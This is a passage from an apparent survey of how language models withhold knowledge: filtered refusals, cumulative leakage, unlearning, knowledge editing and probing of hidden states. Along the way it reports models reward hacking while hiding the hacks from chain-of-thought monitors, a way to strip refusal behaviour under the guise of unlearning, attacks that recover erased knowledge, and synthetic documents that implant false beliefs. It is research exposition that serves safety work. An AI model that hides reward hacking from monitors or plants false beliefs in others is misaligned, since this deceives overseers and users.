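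The replacement can itself reveal the answer it replaces. Suppose the museum's chatbot answers "no" when a visitor asks about any of the fifteen empty lockers, but declines to answer about locker 11, which holds the prize. The visitor can then read the refusal as "yes" and learn all 4 bits of the prize's location. If the chatbot instead declines to discuss any individual locker, the visitor learns that the subject is off limits but nothing about where the prize is.

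A refusal is safest when it depends only on the question. A filter that checks answers can't meet this condition, because it replaces an answer only when it finds forbidden content. A user who sees the filter's standard message can therefore infer that the original answer contained some.

A more helpful refusal may also show more precisely what the model is withholding. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 listed the kinds of detail it would not provide. This revealed little because the user had already named them, but naming further details would show an adversary what to look for. False answers better hide what is being withheld, but they mislead everyone who believes them.

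### Harmless answers that add up

Blocking each dangerous answer may not be enough if several permitted answers together reveal the same thing. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure this. Let p₀ be the probability that an adversary gives to the forbidden answer before talking to the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

L = p₁ log₂(p₁ / p₀).

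The logarithm measures how much the adversary's confidence grew. Multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to increases that leave the adversary nearly certain. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but the first scores 0.03 and the second 2.85.

Suppose the museum's lockers stand in four rows of four, numbered from left to right and top to bottom. The chatbot won't say which locker has the prize, but it answers general questions about the location. A visitor asks four such questions.

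| Answer | Lockers still possible | Probability of locker 11 | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 16 | 6.25% | 0 |
| It is in the bottom two rows | 8 | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| It is in the right-hand half | 4 | 25% | 0.5 |
| It is in an odd-numbered row | 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| The locker has an odd number | 1 | 100% | 4 |

Any one of these answers leaves eight possible lockers for a visitor who knows nothing else, and scores only 0.125. A filter that treated each answer as the visitor's first would compute a total of 0.5. The true total is 4, because the last answer identifies the right locker for a visitor who has already narrowed the options to two.

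Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit on how fast leakage can add up. Let ε be the most that one reply can leak on average, whatever the question and whichever adversary asks it. Then k replies leak at most

kε + D,

where D accounts for the way the replies depend on one another. If the secret fixes every reply, as it does here, D is zero. The designer has to choose ε with well-informed adversaries in mind. For a visitor who is down to two lockers, one of these answers leaks 1 bit, so ε is 1 and the limit for four answers is 4 bits. In this case the visitor gets all of them.

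To lower ε, the museum can withhold answers at random. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that gives the real answer with probability

t = ε / M,

where M is the leakage in the worst case without any protection, and otherwise sends an empty reply. (If ε is larger than M, the chatbot always answers.) With M at 1 bit and a target of 0.1 bits per question, the chatbot answers one question in ten. Four questions then leak at most 0.4 bits on average. The limit covers only the average, so one visitor in 10,000 will get all four answers and find the locker.

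This makes the chatbot less useful to honest visitors. Someone who uses a wheelchair may ask whether the prize is in the bottom two rows because they can't reach the others. The chatbot can't distinguish this visitor from a cheat, so nine times out of ten the visitor gets no useful answer. If the museum allows forty questions and still wants to leak no more than 0.4 bits, the chatbot can answer only one in a hundred. In general, the mechanism multiplies the model's usefulness by t on the questions it covers.

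Glukhov and colleagues also prove that every method with such a guarantee involves some trade-off. An honest user can still learn plenty that the secret doesn't determine, such as when the café opens. The trade-off arises when the answers to honest and forbidden questions overlap, as they often do in biology and computer security.

The proof allows one other way to keep the model informative, by making adversaries more confident of something permitted. The measure counts only belief in the forbidden answer, so convincing a visitor that the prize is in locker 3 counts as no leakage. The same weakness made swapped pronouns look safe in patients' notes. The designer can correct for it by including adversaries who know the chatbot lies.

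The limit is hard to apply to a real chatbot because nobody can check every possible question and every kind of prior knowledge, but the measure is easier to use. Glukhov and colleagues tested small AI models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and let them consult a larger model behind filters that checked both questions and answers. For each question, they recorded how much the small model's confidence in the right answer had grown.

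Combining permitted answers leaked more information than trying to force a forbidden one. On biology, combining answers scored an average of 0.59 with one small model, compared with 0.28 for forcing an answer. With another small model, the averages were 0.95 and 0.43. On chemistry, the difference was clear for only one model. Both models were from 2024 and had seven or eight billion weights, and current models are much better at drawing conclusions from scattered facts.

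Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to failed anonymisation. Filtering a model's answers one at a time is the same mistake as checking a dataset's columns one at a time before publishing it.

### Cleaning up the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this monitoring a promising but fragile safeguard and recommends that developers consider how their training decisions affect it. Training that makes the reasoning look better may only teach the model to leave things out.

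*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task, for instance by tampering with a test.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, the penalty made terms related to hacking 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. But signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

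The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. After the penalty, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks in its reasoning, so the reasoning remained useful to a monitor. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

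Such mistakes have happened elsewhere. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and this was at least the second such incident at the company.

Training that scores only a model's final answers may still change what the model reveals in its reasoning. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models for admitting in their final answers that they had cheated, and the models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning. OpenAI's safe-completion training scores only final answers, so it could have a similar side effect, though toy experiments can't show how large it would be.

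### Why developers still replace answers

Replacing answers takes little extra compute. CURE adds 14 million weights to a model with billions. Replies take only 1.32 times as long on average because the corrector rewrites only the drafts that leak. CURE is also easy to update. If the museum moves the prize, it changes one line in the exclusion list. When Kim and colleagues made twenty requests in a row to exclude more facts, CURE kept working and the model stayed as capable as before. NPO, which retrains the model instead, made it practically unusable after a few requests.

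Mistakes are also easy to reverse. A developer who finds that a filter blocks cancer researchers can correct it the same day, because the knowledge is still in the model. If the knowledge had been successfully removed, the developer would have to train the model on it again.

These advantages matter most when people can reach the model only through a service that the developer runs. The developer can then look at a whole conversation instead of one answer, limit the number of questions and close accounts. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon describes a combination of model training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, monitoring and account enforcement after release, and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. Trusted access generally lets vetted users get help that the service withholds from others, so the restrictions hinder honest experts less. Google separately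 evaluates whether its safeguards cover the right content and whether they withstand attack.

A monitored service can tolerate some residual information, because an adversary has to extract it through a channel that the developer can watch and close. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the filters, exclusion list or account limits, so any protection has to come from how training changed the model.

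## Redirecting a model's knowledge to a harmless target

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can change them so that the model gives a harmless answer to a forbidden question. The museum could train its treasure-hunt chatbot to answer questions about the prize with a vague remark about lockers, "I don't know", a string of nonsense, or the number of an empty locker. The choice of replacement answer affects what honest visitors read and how easily someone can tell that the museum has hidden something.

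Most researchers who developed these methods called them unlearning. Several reported that the knowledge was gone, but later tests often showed that it was still there.

### A generic answer

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2, a small language model, forget the Harry Potter books. The obvious method, penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, works badly because most words in a novel are predictable from ordinary English. A penalty on "Hello. My name is Harry", for example, mainly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". If the penalty makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model switches to "Hermione".

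Eldan and Russinovich instead gave the model different words to predict. For each word in the books, they estimated in two steps what a model that had not been trained on them would have predicted.

GPT-4 first listed expressions peculiar to the Harry Potter books and suggested a generic replacement for each, which produced a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. Hogwarts became Mystic Academy, Quidditch became Skyball and Harry became Jon. The original model then processed the text with these replacements and assigned a score, v_base, to every possible next token.

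Next, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it continued even "The scar on his" with "forehead". Call this copy's scores for the unaltered text v_reinforced. The generic prediction is the token with the highest score in

v_generic = v_base − α × max(0, v_reinforced − v_base),

where α was 5. A token that scores higher with the reinforced copy loses five times the difference, and every other token keeps its score.

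Invented scores for the word after "Harry Potter studies" can illustrate the method. With an ordinary name in place of Harry's, the original model gives "magic" a score of 4 and "law" a score of 3. Given the real sentence, the reinforced copy gives them 9 and 2. The score for "magic" rose by 5 in the reinforced copy, so the method subtracts five times that increase from the original score, giving 4 − 5 × 5 = −21. The score for "law" did not rise, so it stays at 3 and "law" becomes the top prediction. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the original model to make the generic prediction when given the real sentence, with Harry's name in it. In their experiment, 120 steps of this training cut the probability of "magic" after these words from 22% to zero and raised the probability of "the" from 9% to 57%.

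The training method in "Who's Harry Potter?" tries to break the link between Harry and magic. The paper rejects the simpler trick of making the model treat the word "Harry" as if it were "Jon", because a user could undo that by writing "Jon" in the question and reading "Jon" as "Harry" in the answer.

Consistency was a problem here, as it is for surrogates in documents. If a passage introduces Harry and he then gives his name, the method would teach the model to continue with "Jon". Eldan and Russinovich therefore left repeated mentions out of the training.

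The procedure took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for the model's original training. The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and its scores on standard tests of general ability fell by less than three percentage points. Afterward, the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. It still listed Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools, but attributed it to a different series.

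Eldan and Russinovich published the model and invited others to attack it. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that the model could still answer questions about the books roughly as well as the original, and that it had lost some knowledge of related subjects. Eldan and Russinovich also doubted that the method would work as well on textbooks, which have fewer distinctive names. That is a serious limit for hazardous knowledge, much of which is in technical writing.

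### "I don't know"

A developer can also train the model to say that it can't answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can do this by pairing a refusal with the true answer for each question in the forget set. Training makes the refusal more likely relative to the true answer, with a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) only makes the true answer less likely, without specifying a replacement.

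Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, change the hidden states instead. They start with questions that the model already declines, which can be harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. At a chosen layer, they average the states for these questions and the states for the forget set. The difference is

r = (average for declined questions) − (average for forget set).

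They then train the model to move every forget-set state *a* to *a* + r and leave the states for other questions unchanged. Suppose each state had only two numbers, and the states averaged (1, 5) for declined questions and (4, 1) for the forget set. Then r is (−3, 4), and a forget-set state at (5, 1) moves to (2, 5), among the states for declined questions.

Training changes only one matrix, the down-projection, which is the last step in the part of a layer that researchers believe stores much of the model's factual knowledge. To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues look for one where the model refuses by saying it lacks the information. They avoid layers where it says the request is dangerous, because that would be the wrong reason to withhold the date of a contract.

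They tested LUNAR on invented contracts between invented companies. Their main score is

100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²),

where F is the overlap between the model's answers and the true answers for the forget set, and R is the same overlap for everything it should still know. Zero is perfect. With Llama 2, LUNAR scored 7.8, DPO 22.8 and NPO 39.8.

The reference model, trained without the forgotten contracts, scored 34.1, much worse than LUNAR, because its guesses partly matched the true dates. A model therefore scores better by refusing to answer than by guessing without knowing the answer.

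The formula for LUNAR also shows why the method need not remove anything. Adding the same r to every state keeps the distances between states the same and can be undone by subtracting r, so an exact shift loses no information. Shen and colleagues had little success recovering the answers by subtracting r, and suggest that this is because training doesn't move each state exactly where it should. But *Red teaming LLM unlearning* reports that someone with both the original and the changed weights recovered every answer by cancelling a single direction.

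### Noise

A developer can redirect a model's hazardous knowledge by making the associated hidden states meaningless. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this, now known as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), along with a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most sensitive details.

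RMU compares h(x), the state that the changing model computes for a text x, with h₀(x), the original model's state. The training minimises

L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

E means an average over a set of texts, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance. The random direction u is drawn once, and c scales it up. The first term pulls the states for every hazardous text towards the same random point, so the later layers get no usable input. The second term keeps the states for ordinary texts close to where they were, and α sets the weight of that term.

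If the first term reached zero, all hazardous texts would have the same state at that layer. Merging their states this way, unlike LUNAR's shift, would destroy information at that layer. In practice the term doesn't reach zero, and training changes the weights of only a few layers.

An early version of the method, called CUT, added a direction to the original state instead of replacing the state with noise. Li and colleagues calculated this direction by subtracting the state for the prompt "You are an expert at [subject]" from the state for "You are a novice at [subject]". In a small model called Zephyr, CUT lowered the score on a hazardous biology test from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

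The novice direction was not necessary. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a random direction to Zephyr's states and reduced its average score on hazardous biology and computer security from 54.4% to 25.6%. But the direction has to stay the same throughout training. When they drew a new one at every step, the updates cancelled out and the score fell only to 53.1%.

RMU has resisted simple attacks better than some other unlearning methods. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight methods and found RMU robust, but adding Hindi filler text to the questions recovered 57.3% accuracy from a model treated with another method, ELM. These attacks only vary the prompt, though, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of redirection may amount to "superficial masking".

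### Away from the original

*Circuit breakers* is the common name for a method that sets no destination at all. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced it, under the technical name representation rerouting, to stop harmful answers rather than to remove particular facts. On texts that contain harmful answers, the training minimises

max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))).

The cosine is 1 if the new state points in the same direction as the original and 0 if the two are at right angles. The training stops pushing them apart once they are at right angles, and the new state can take any of the many perpendicular directions. As in RMU, a second term keeps the states for ordinary texts close to where they were.

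The training uses harmful answers as well as requests, so it can interrupt an answer that has already begun. This helps because an attacker can sometimes write the first words of a harmful answer and let the model continue. In tests of this attack, the model's hidden-state vectors turned away from their original directions and often became much longer. These changes are large enough for a developer to detect when a circuit breaker has activated.

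The paper reported strong resistance even to attacks on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. Someone who has the weights can adjust these numbers directly instead of looking for words that work. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to such an attack, and it succeeded every time. Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over to attackers who can only type text, but it is directly relevant to models with published weights.

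### A false fact

A developer can overwrite a single fact through knowledge editing. For example, an outdated model may complete "The chancellor of Germany is" with Olaf Scholz, and an edit can change this to Friedrich Merz. The museum could use the same method to make the model give the prize's location as locker 3 instead of locker 11.

ROME, a well-known editing method, changes one matrix W inside the model by adding a matrix made from two lists of numbers, u and v:

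W′ = W + u vᵀ.

When a state h reaches the new matrix, the result is

W′h = Wh + (v·h) u.

The number v·h measures how far h points along v. The editor chooses v so that this number is large when the text concerns the prize and close to zero otherwise. The editor chooses u so that adding it makes the later layers produce "3". The added matrix is rank-one because it has only one output direction.

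Editing takes little compute, but a single edit may not change everything that follows from a sentence such as "the prize is in locker 3". A visitor could ask which lockers are empty, or whether the prize is in the bottom row. To change these related answers too, a developer can train the model on synthetic documents that assume the false claim is true. Another language model writes them as news articles, textbook passages, scripts and other formats. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 such documents for each fact and trained on them once.

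*Believe It or Not* (2025) compared how firmly knowledge editing and training on documents implant a false claim in a model. Knowledge editing usually produced shallow changes. Models trained on documents often used the claim much as they used real knowledge, including when they were asked indirect questions or challenged. Claims that contradicted basic facts about the world were implanted less firmly.

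The documents don't have to be convincing. The original model rated most of them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that began with a warning. After training, the model rated the documents about its own implanted fact as more realistic.

False claims can also go in the prompt instead of being trained into the weights. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained a model to accept any claim in a marked section of its prompt. This worked better than stating the claims to an ordinary model, but when users argued with it, the model abandoned the claims more easily than models trained on documents did.

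### A neighbouring picture

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and, guided by the user's prompt, repeatedly remove some of it until a picture appears. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced concept ablation, which makes a prompt for one thing produce a picture of something similar. In one example, the model learns to draw an ordinary cat when a user asks for Grumpy Cat, a famous cat with a permanent frown.

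As with Harry Potter, the researchers first tried to penalise the model for getting the target right, and this spoiled its pictures of closely related things. They then gave it a replacement, called the anchor, which should be similar to the target or a broader category that includes it. One version of the method generates pictures of ordinary cats and labels them "Grumpy Cat". Following the notation of *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), a later study of the method, the training minimises

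E[ w_t ‖ε − Φ(x_t, c*, t)‖ ],

where x_t is a picture of an ordinary cat with random noise ε added, and c* is the prompt that mentions Grumpy Cat. Φ is the model's estimate of the noise at step t, and w_t is a weight for that step. To get the noise right, the model has to assume that there is an ordinary cat underneath.

The original study reported that the method stopped the model from drawing the target while keeping related concepts. But the protection depends on the words in the prompt. Also in 2023, Pham and colleagues showed that attackers could bring back concepts erased by seven methods, including this one, by searching for artificial input words that produced them.

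### Choosing a destination

Shen and colleagues give several models' answers to the same question about the effective date of an invented contract. The true date is 06-02-1998.

| Treatment | Answer |
|---|---|
| Training without the contract | 05-09-2002 |
| NPO | 05-09-2019 |
| DPO | "I'm not sure what you're asking." |
| LUNAR | It can't determine the effective date (names both companies) |

None of the four answers reveals the true date, but two give a false date without warning. LUNAR's answer is the most useful because it shows that the model understood the question. A developer who wants the model to be honest may therefore prefer it to the answer of a reference model that never saw the contract. However, the refusal also confirms that the model recognises the question as special.

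When noise makes a model produce gibberish, a user can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has misunderstood the question or is broken. Dang and colleagues mention ReVa, a variant of RMU that replaces the random direction with a refusal direction for the sake of honesty.

A plausible false fact in a model's weights misleads honest users just as CURE's false answers do. An operator can correct CURE's exclusion list in minutes, but people can keep using their copies of a published model for years. Replacement in image generators is less likely to mislead users, because someone who gets an ordinary cat instead of Grumpy Cat can usually see that something is missing.

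No choice of target fully protects related knowledge. CUT preserved university-level biology and computer science, but the model did much worse on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what it was meant to forget. This was partly because of the texts used in training to preserve the model's other knowledge. Li and colleagues had collected harmless texts on the same subjects, but CUT worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because texts close to the forget set risked teaching the model that material again. They also decided not to apply CUT to chemistry, where they were less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage.

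*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that the noise itself causes RMU's damage because it disturbs hidden states regardless of which features they encode, and proposes changing only selected features. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that nobody can read RMU's changes from the weights, so a developer has to find the damage by testing.

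Refusals can also spread beyond their target. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were meant to forget the relationship between two companies. Some also declined to answer questions about one of those companies and any other.

### Side effects that the developer can choose

Dang and colleagues showed that the choice of target direction can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the forgotten subject. They used the same training but replaced the random direction with directions that represent concepts such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal.

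To find such a direction, they collected two sets of prompts that differed in the concept, trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's hidden states on the two sets, and used the classifier's weights as the direction. The forget set still consisted of texts about hazardous biology and computer security, and only the target direction changed.

The table shows the results for Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights. The last column gives the share of harmless instructions that the model refused.

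| Direction added to the forget set | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge | Harmless instructions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Random | 34.0% | 62.7% | 4.8% |
| Refusal | 31.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

On the two standard scores, the refusal direction worked as well as the random one. But the model refused every harmless instruction in the test, which made it useless. One likely reason is that the training preserved the model's behavior only on Wikipedia articles, which contain no instructions, so nothing protected its ability to follow them.

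The effect can also be dangerous. When Dang and colleagues trained Llama 3 to remove the refusal direction from its internal states on the forget set, its hazardous knowledge score fell to 38.4%, but its refusal rate for harmful instructions also fell, from 98.1% to 1.9%. Someone could disable a model's safety training this way and present it as a safety measure, although the model's general knowledge score also dropped, to 55.1%.

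Other directions had milder or useful effects. A truthfulness direction raised Zephyr's score on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%. A direction for naming capitals raised the model's accuracy from 24.6% to 69.0% on prompts that gave a country but didn't say what to do with it. These gains came from training on texts about hazardous subjects, which were unrelated to capitals.

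A random direction mostly avoids such effects because it is unlikely to resemble any given concept. In a space with d dimensions, the probability that the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is at most ε, in either direction, is at least

1 − 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε² / 2),

provided that ε isn't too small. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05, this comes to 98.8%. The guarantee covers one concept at a time, though, and says nothing about how the noise disrupts the model. In one sentiment test, a random direction made another small model, Mistral, give an answer that was neither "positive" nor "negative" 93.2% of the time. The original model always gave one of the two.

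### Seeing where the black box is

A model's refusal can reveal where it is withholding information, much as a black box on a page shows where text was redacted. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant whose developer has suppressed the link between a patient and HIV treatment. The assistant answers other questions about the patient normally but refuses to answer one about HIV treatment. Even though it never confirms the treatment, the unusual refusal suggests that there was something to hide.

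Earlier attacks usually assumed that the adversary already knew which questions the developer had suppressed. Au and colleagues instead tried to find those questions. Their adversary sees only the model's text replies, but has a collection of questions that the model still answers. The attack recombines the names and question patterns in this collection and concentrates on the combinations that produce unusual refusals.

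They tested this on models treated with DPO, NPO and LUNAR. The attack always found the person or companies the models were supposed to forget, and it reconstructed up to 95% of the suppressed questions. It needed up to 99.7% fewer queries than trying every combination. It works only if the suppressed names also appear in questions the model still answers, but this is common because developers usually want to hide only the private facts about someone.

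The attack recovers questions but not their answers. How much this reveals depends on the question, as with the width of a gap in a redacted document. "When did the company sign the contract?" leaves thousands of possible dates, but a refusal to say whether one company is about to buy another leaves very little to guess.

Plausible answers are much harder to spot. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues made models forget the answer to one question at a time and give a believable wrong answer instead. They then showed GPT-4 a model's answers to five questions and asked which one the model had unlearned. GPT-4 was right 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. As with a good surrogate, the text gave almost no sign of which answer had been replaced.

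With access to the weights, Mou and colleagues could usually find the question. They calculated the gradient for each question, which measures how strongly training on it would change the weights. Choosing the question with the largest gradient was right about 40% of the time. The unlearning had changed only small added matrices, called LoRA layers, so they also compared the gradients in these layers with those in the original weights. This identified the right question 99% of the time.

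A version of this attack also worked without a short list. It searched 2,878 possible questions, first by topic and then one at a time, and found the right one in 27 of 30 models. A developer can make the attack harder by merging the added matrices into the main weights before release, as Shen and colleagues do with LUNAR, because that leaves no separate part to compare.

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from the originals. The classifiers reached over 90% accuracy even on replies to questions unrelated to the forgotten subject, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. The classifiers worked best on the hidden states just before the model scores the next token. A classifier trained on one model often worked on others.

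This seems to conflict with the results from *FUMA*, where the text revealed almost nothing, but the tasks differ. Chen and colleagues' models had unlearned whole fields of hazardous knowledge, through methods such as RMU, and the classifier only had to detect that this had happened. Mou and colleagues' models had each lost one answer, and the attacker had to find which one. A large change is easy to detect because it affects everything the model writes, but detecting it doesn't mean a reader can identify each thing that was removed.

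A developer can make it harder to tell what a refusal protects by having the model refuse a wider range of questions, as when the museum's chatbot declines to discuss any individual locker. But a clinical assistant that declined all questions about patients' treatment would be useless to doctors who need that information.

### Reading and undoing an edit

When a model answers with a planted false fact, users see no refusal, but anyone with the model's weights may be able to read the false fact from them. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) develops ways to do this as a defence against people who plant false claims in published models. The same techniques would help someone uncover a fact that a developer has replaced with a false one.

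To read an edit, the researchers made 600 edits to a model and trained the surrounding weights to produce the new answer from the edited matrix alone, without being given a question. On edits it hadn't seen, the system named the inserted answer more than 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL, an old model, and 91% of the time for the newer Qwen2.5. Applied to the museum's chatbot, this method would reveal locker 3, the false location. It wouldn't reveal where the prize is, but it would show that someone had edited the chatbot and roughly what the edit was about.

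The second technique tries to restore the original answer. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. An edit is usually strong because it has to override the model's existing knowledge, so much of it ends up in the largest few terms. Youssef and colleagues deleted those terms.

| Model | Original answer restored after deleting one term | Best result |
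|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 | 5.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.9% | 62.9% |

The best results required deleting ten to fifteen terms. These figures count only the next token, so they overstate how often the model would give the complete original answer. Even so, the method needs neither the original weights nor any information about the edit. It works because the edit added to the matrix and left the old fact in place.

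The edit was harder to reverse in newer models, partly because it was less concentrated in one term. Deleting whole terms can also disturb other facts that share them. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) therefore proposes shrinking only some of the numbers within each term, to undo one edit and leave others in place.

Training on synthetic documents doesn't confine its changes to one matrix, so there is no obvious place to remove them. But they can still leave traces. *Believe It or Not* found that models represented implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge differently from things they had learned normally. A more plausible false claim stands out less inside the model, and an honest user is more likely to believe it.

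## What a model still knows after its knowledge is redirected

A retrained model can leave information out of its replies while its final hidden state still contains it. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that this can happen because of the model's last step, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. How sensitive this step is to the information limits what a reply can reveal, while the rest of the network determines what the hidden state contains. A visitor to the museum sees only the chatbot's replies, so if it names an empty locker or declines to answer, the retraining will seem to have worked even if the hidden state still contains the information.

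### A direction with no effect on the output

The last step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to get the scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

Take a toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, (a, b), which gives the tokens the scores

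a + 2b, 2b and −a + 2b.

Changing a affects the reply because it changes the differences between the scores, while changing b raises or lowers all three scores equally and so has no effect on the reply. If the toy model stores the prize's location as b = 11, visitors can't learn it from any number of replies, but anyone who can read the hidden state sees it immediately.

Geometrically, the hidden state is a point, and b is a direction in which the point can move without any visible result. Similarly, a bird's shadow at noon shows where the bird is over the ground but not how high it is flying.

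In a real model, a direction may have a very small effect rather than none. For a step of length 1 in direction v, Reisizadeh and colleagues measure how unevenly the scores change:

ε = min_λ maxᵢ |(Wv)ᵢ − λ|.

Here (Wv)ᵢ is the change in token i's score, and λ is the single change that best fits all the tokens. In the toy model, ε is 0 for b and 1 for a.

They then split the hidden state's position along v into μ_S, the average position for each value of the target content S, and noise with variance τ². With R for the hidden state, C for the text so far and Z for the next token, the theorem states that

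I(S;R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

and

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S).

N(μ_S) measures how widely the average positions are spread, and equals their variance if they follow a bell curve. Using the natural logarithm gives results in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If the average positions follow a bell curve with variance 15, the noise has variance 1 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state holds at least 2 bits of information about S, while the next token carries at most 0.002 bits, or none if ε is 0.

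The lower bound holds because the position along v is a signal plus noise, and noise of a given size can hide only a limited amount of the signal. The upper bound holds because changing S shifts the scores unevenly by at most ε times the distance along v, which barely changes the probabilities.

Some of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic. It treats the noise as independent of the text, although in an ordinary network the text determines the hidden state exactly. The lower bound is also uninformative when S has a fixed list of possible values, such as sixteen lockers, because N(μ_S) is then zero. The toy model doesn't need these assumptions, so it shows that the hidden state can carry information about S even when the output reveals none. Only experiments can show whether this happens in trained models.

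### Reading the hidden states

A probe is a small model trained to read information out of another model's hidden states. Researchers tested RMU, which pushes the hidden states for hazardous texts towards noise, with linear probes, which answer multiple-choice questions using weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state. RMU did well on this test. But a model can fail multiple-choice questions just because the ranking of a few tokens is scrambled at one point in the text.

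Reisizadeh and colleagues instead used generative probes, which write out an answer word by word. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's output layer and reads the hidden states of one layer. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget set questions and tested it on the other 20%.

The experiments used news articles, hazardous biology and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Almost every unlearning method left more information in the hidden states than appeared in the outputs. On biology, an AI judge scored the outputs from three methods at almost zero, but probes still recovered substantial content from the hidden states. RMU scored better than two of these methods on multiple-choice questions (31.2%, compared with 41.6% and 42.5%, where lower is better), yet generative probes recovered much more from its hidden states than from theirs.

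One of the news questions asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, which makes true answers less likely, the model answered 2004. A probe three layers earlier gave the correct year, 2005.

A probe may have learned an answer in its own training instead of finding it in the model. These probes are large, with about 131 million parameters for LLaMA2-7B, the model in the news test. Testing on held-out questions helps detect such memorization, but TOFU's 400 questions cover only 20 authors, so the training and test questions probably concern many of the same people. Reisizadeh and colleagues also didn't probe a reference model that had never seen the forget set, so we can't tell how often a probe would have guessed 2005 anyway.

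### Training a model against its probes

As a remedy, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains the best probes it can at several layers, then changes the model to make those probes fail. The training minimises

L_forget + α L_retain − β L_probe,

where L_forget penalises forbidden content in the output, L_retain penalises damage to other knowledge, and L_probe is the probes' average error. The minus sign means that the total improves as the probes get worse.

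The researchers tested PARS by relearning, that is, by training an unlearned model a little further to see whether the lost knowledge comes back. The table shows the results for news articles, on scales from 0 to 100 where lower is better. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, and SimNPO and SURE are other unlearning methods.

| Method | Articles' wording recalled before relearning | Wording recalled after relearning | Facts recalled after relearning |
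|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 45.3 |

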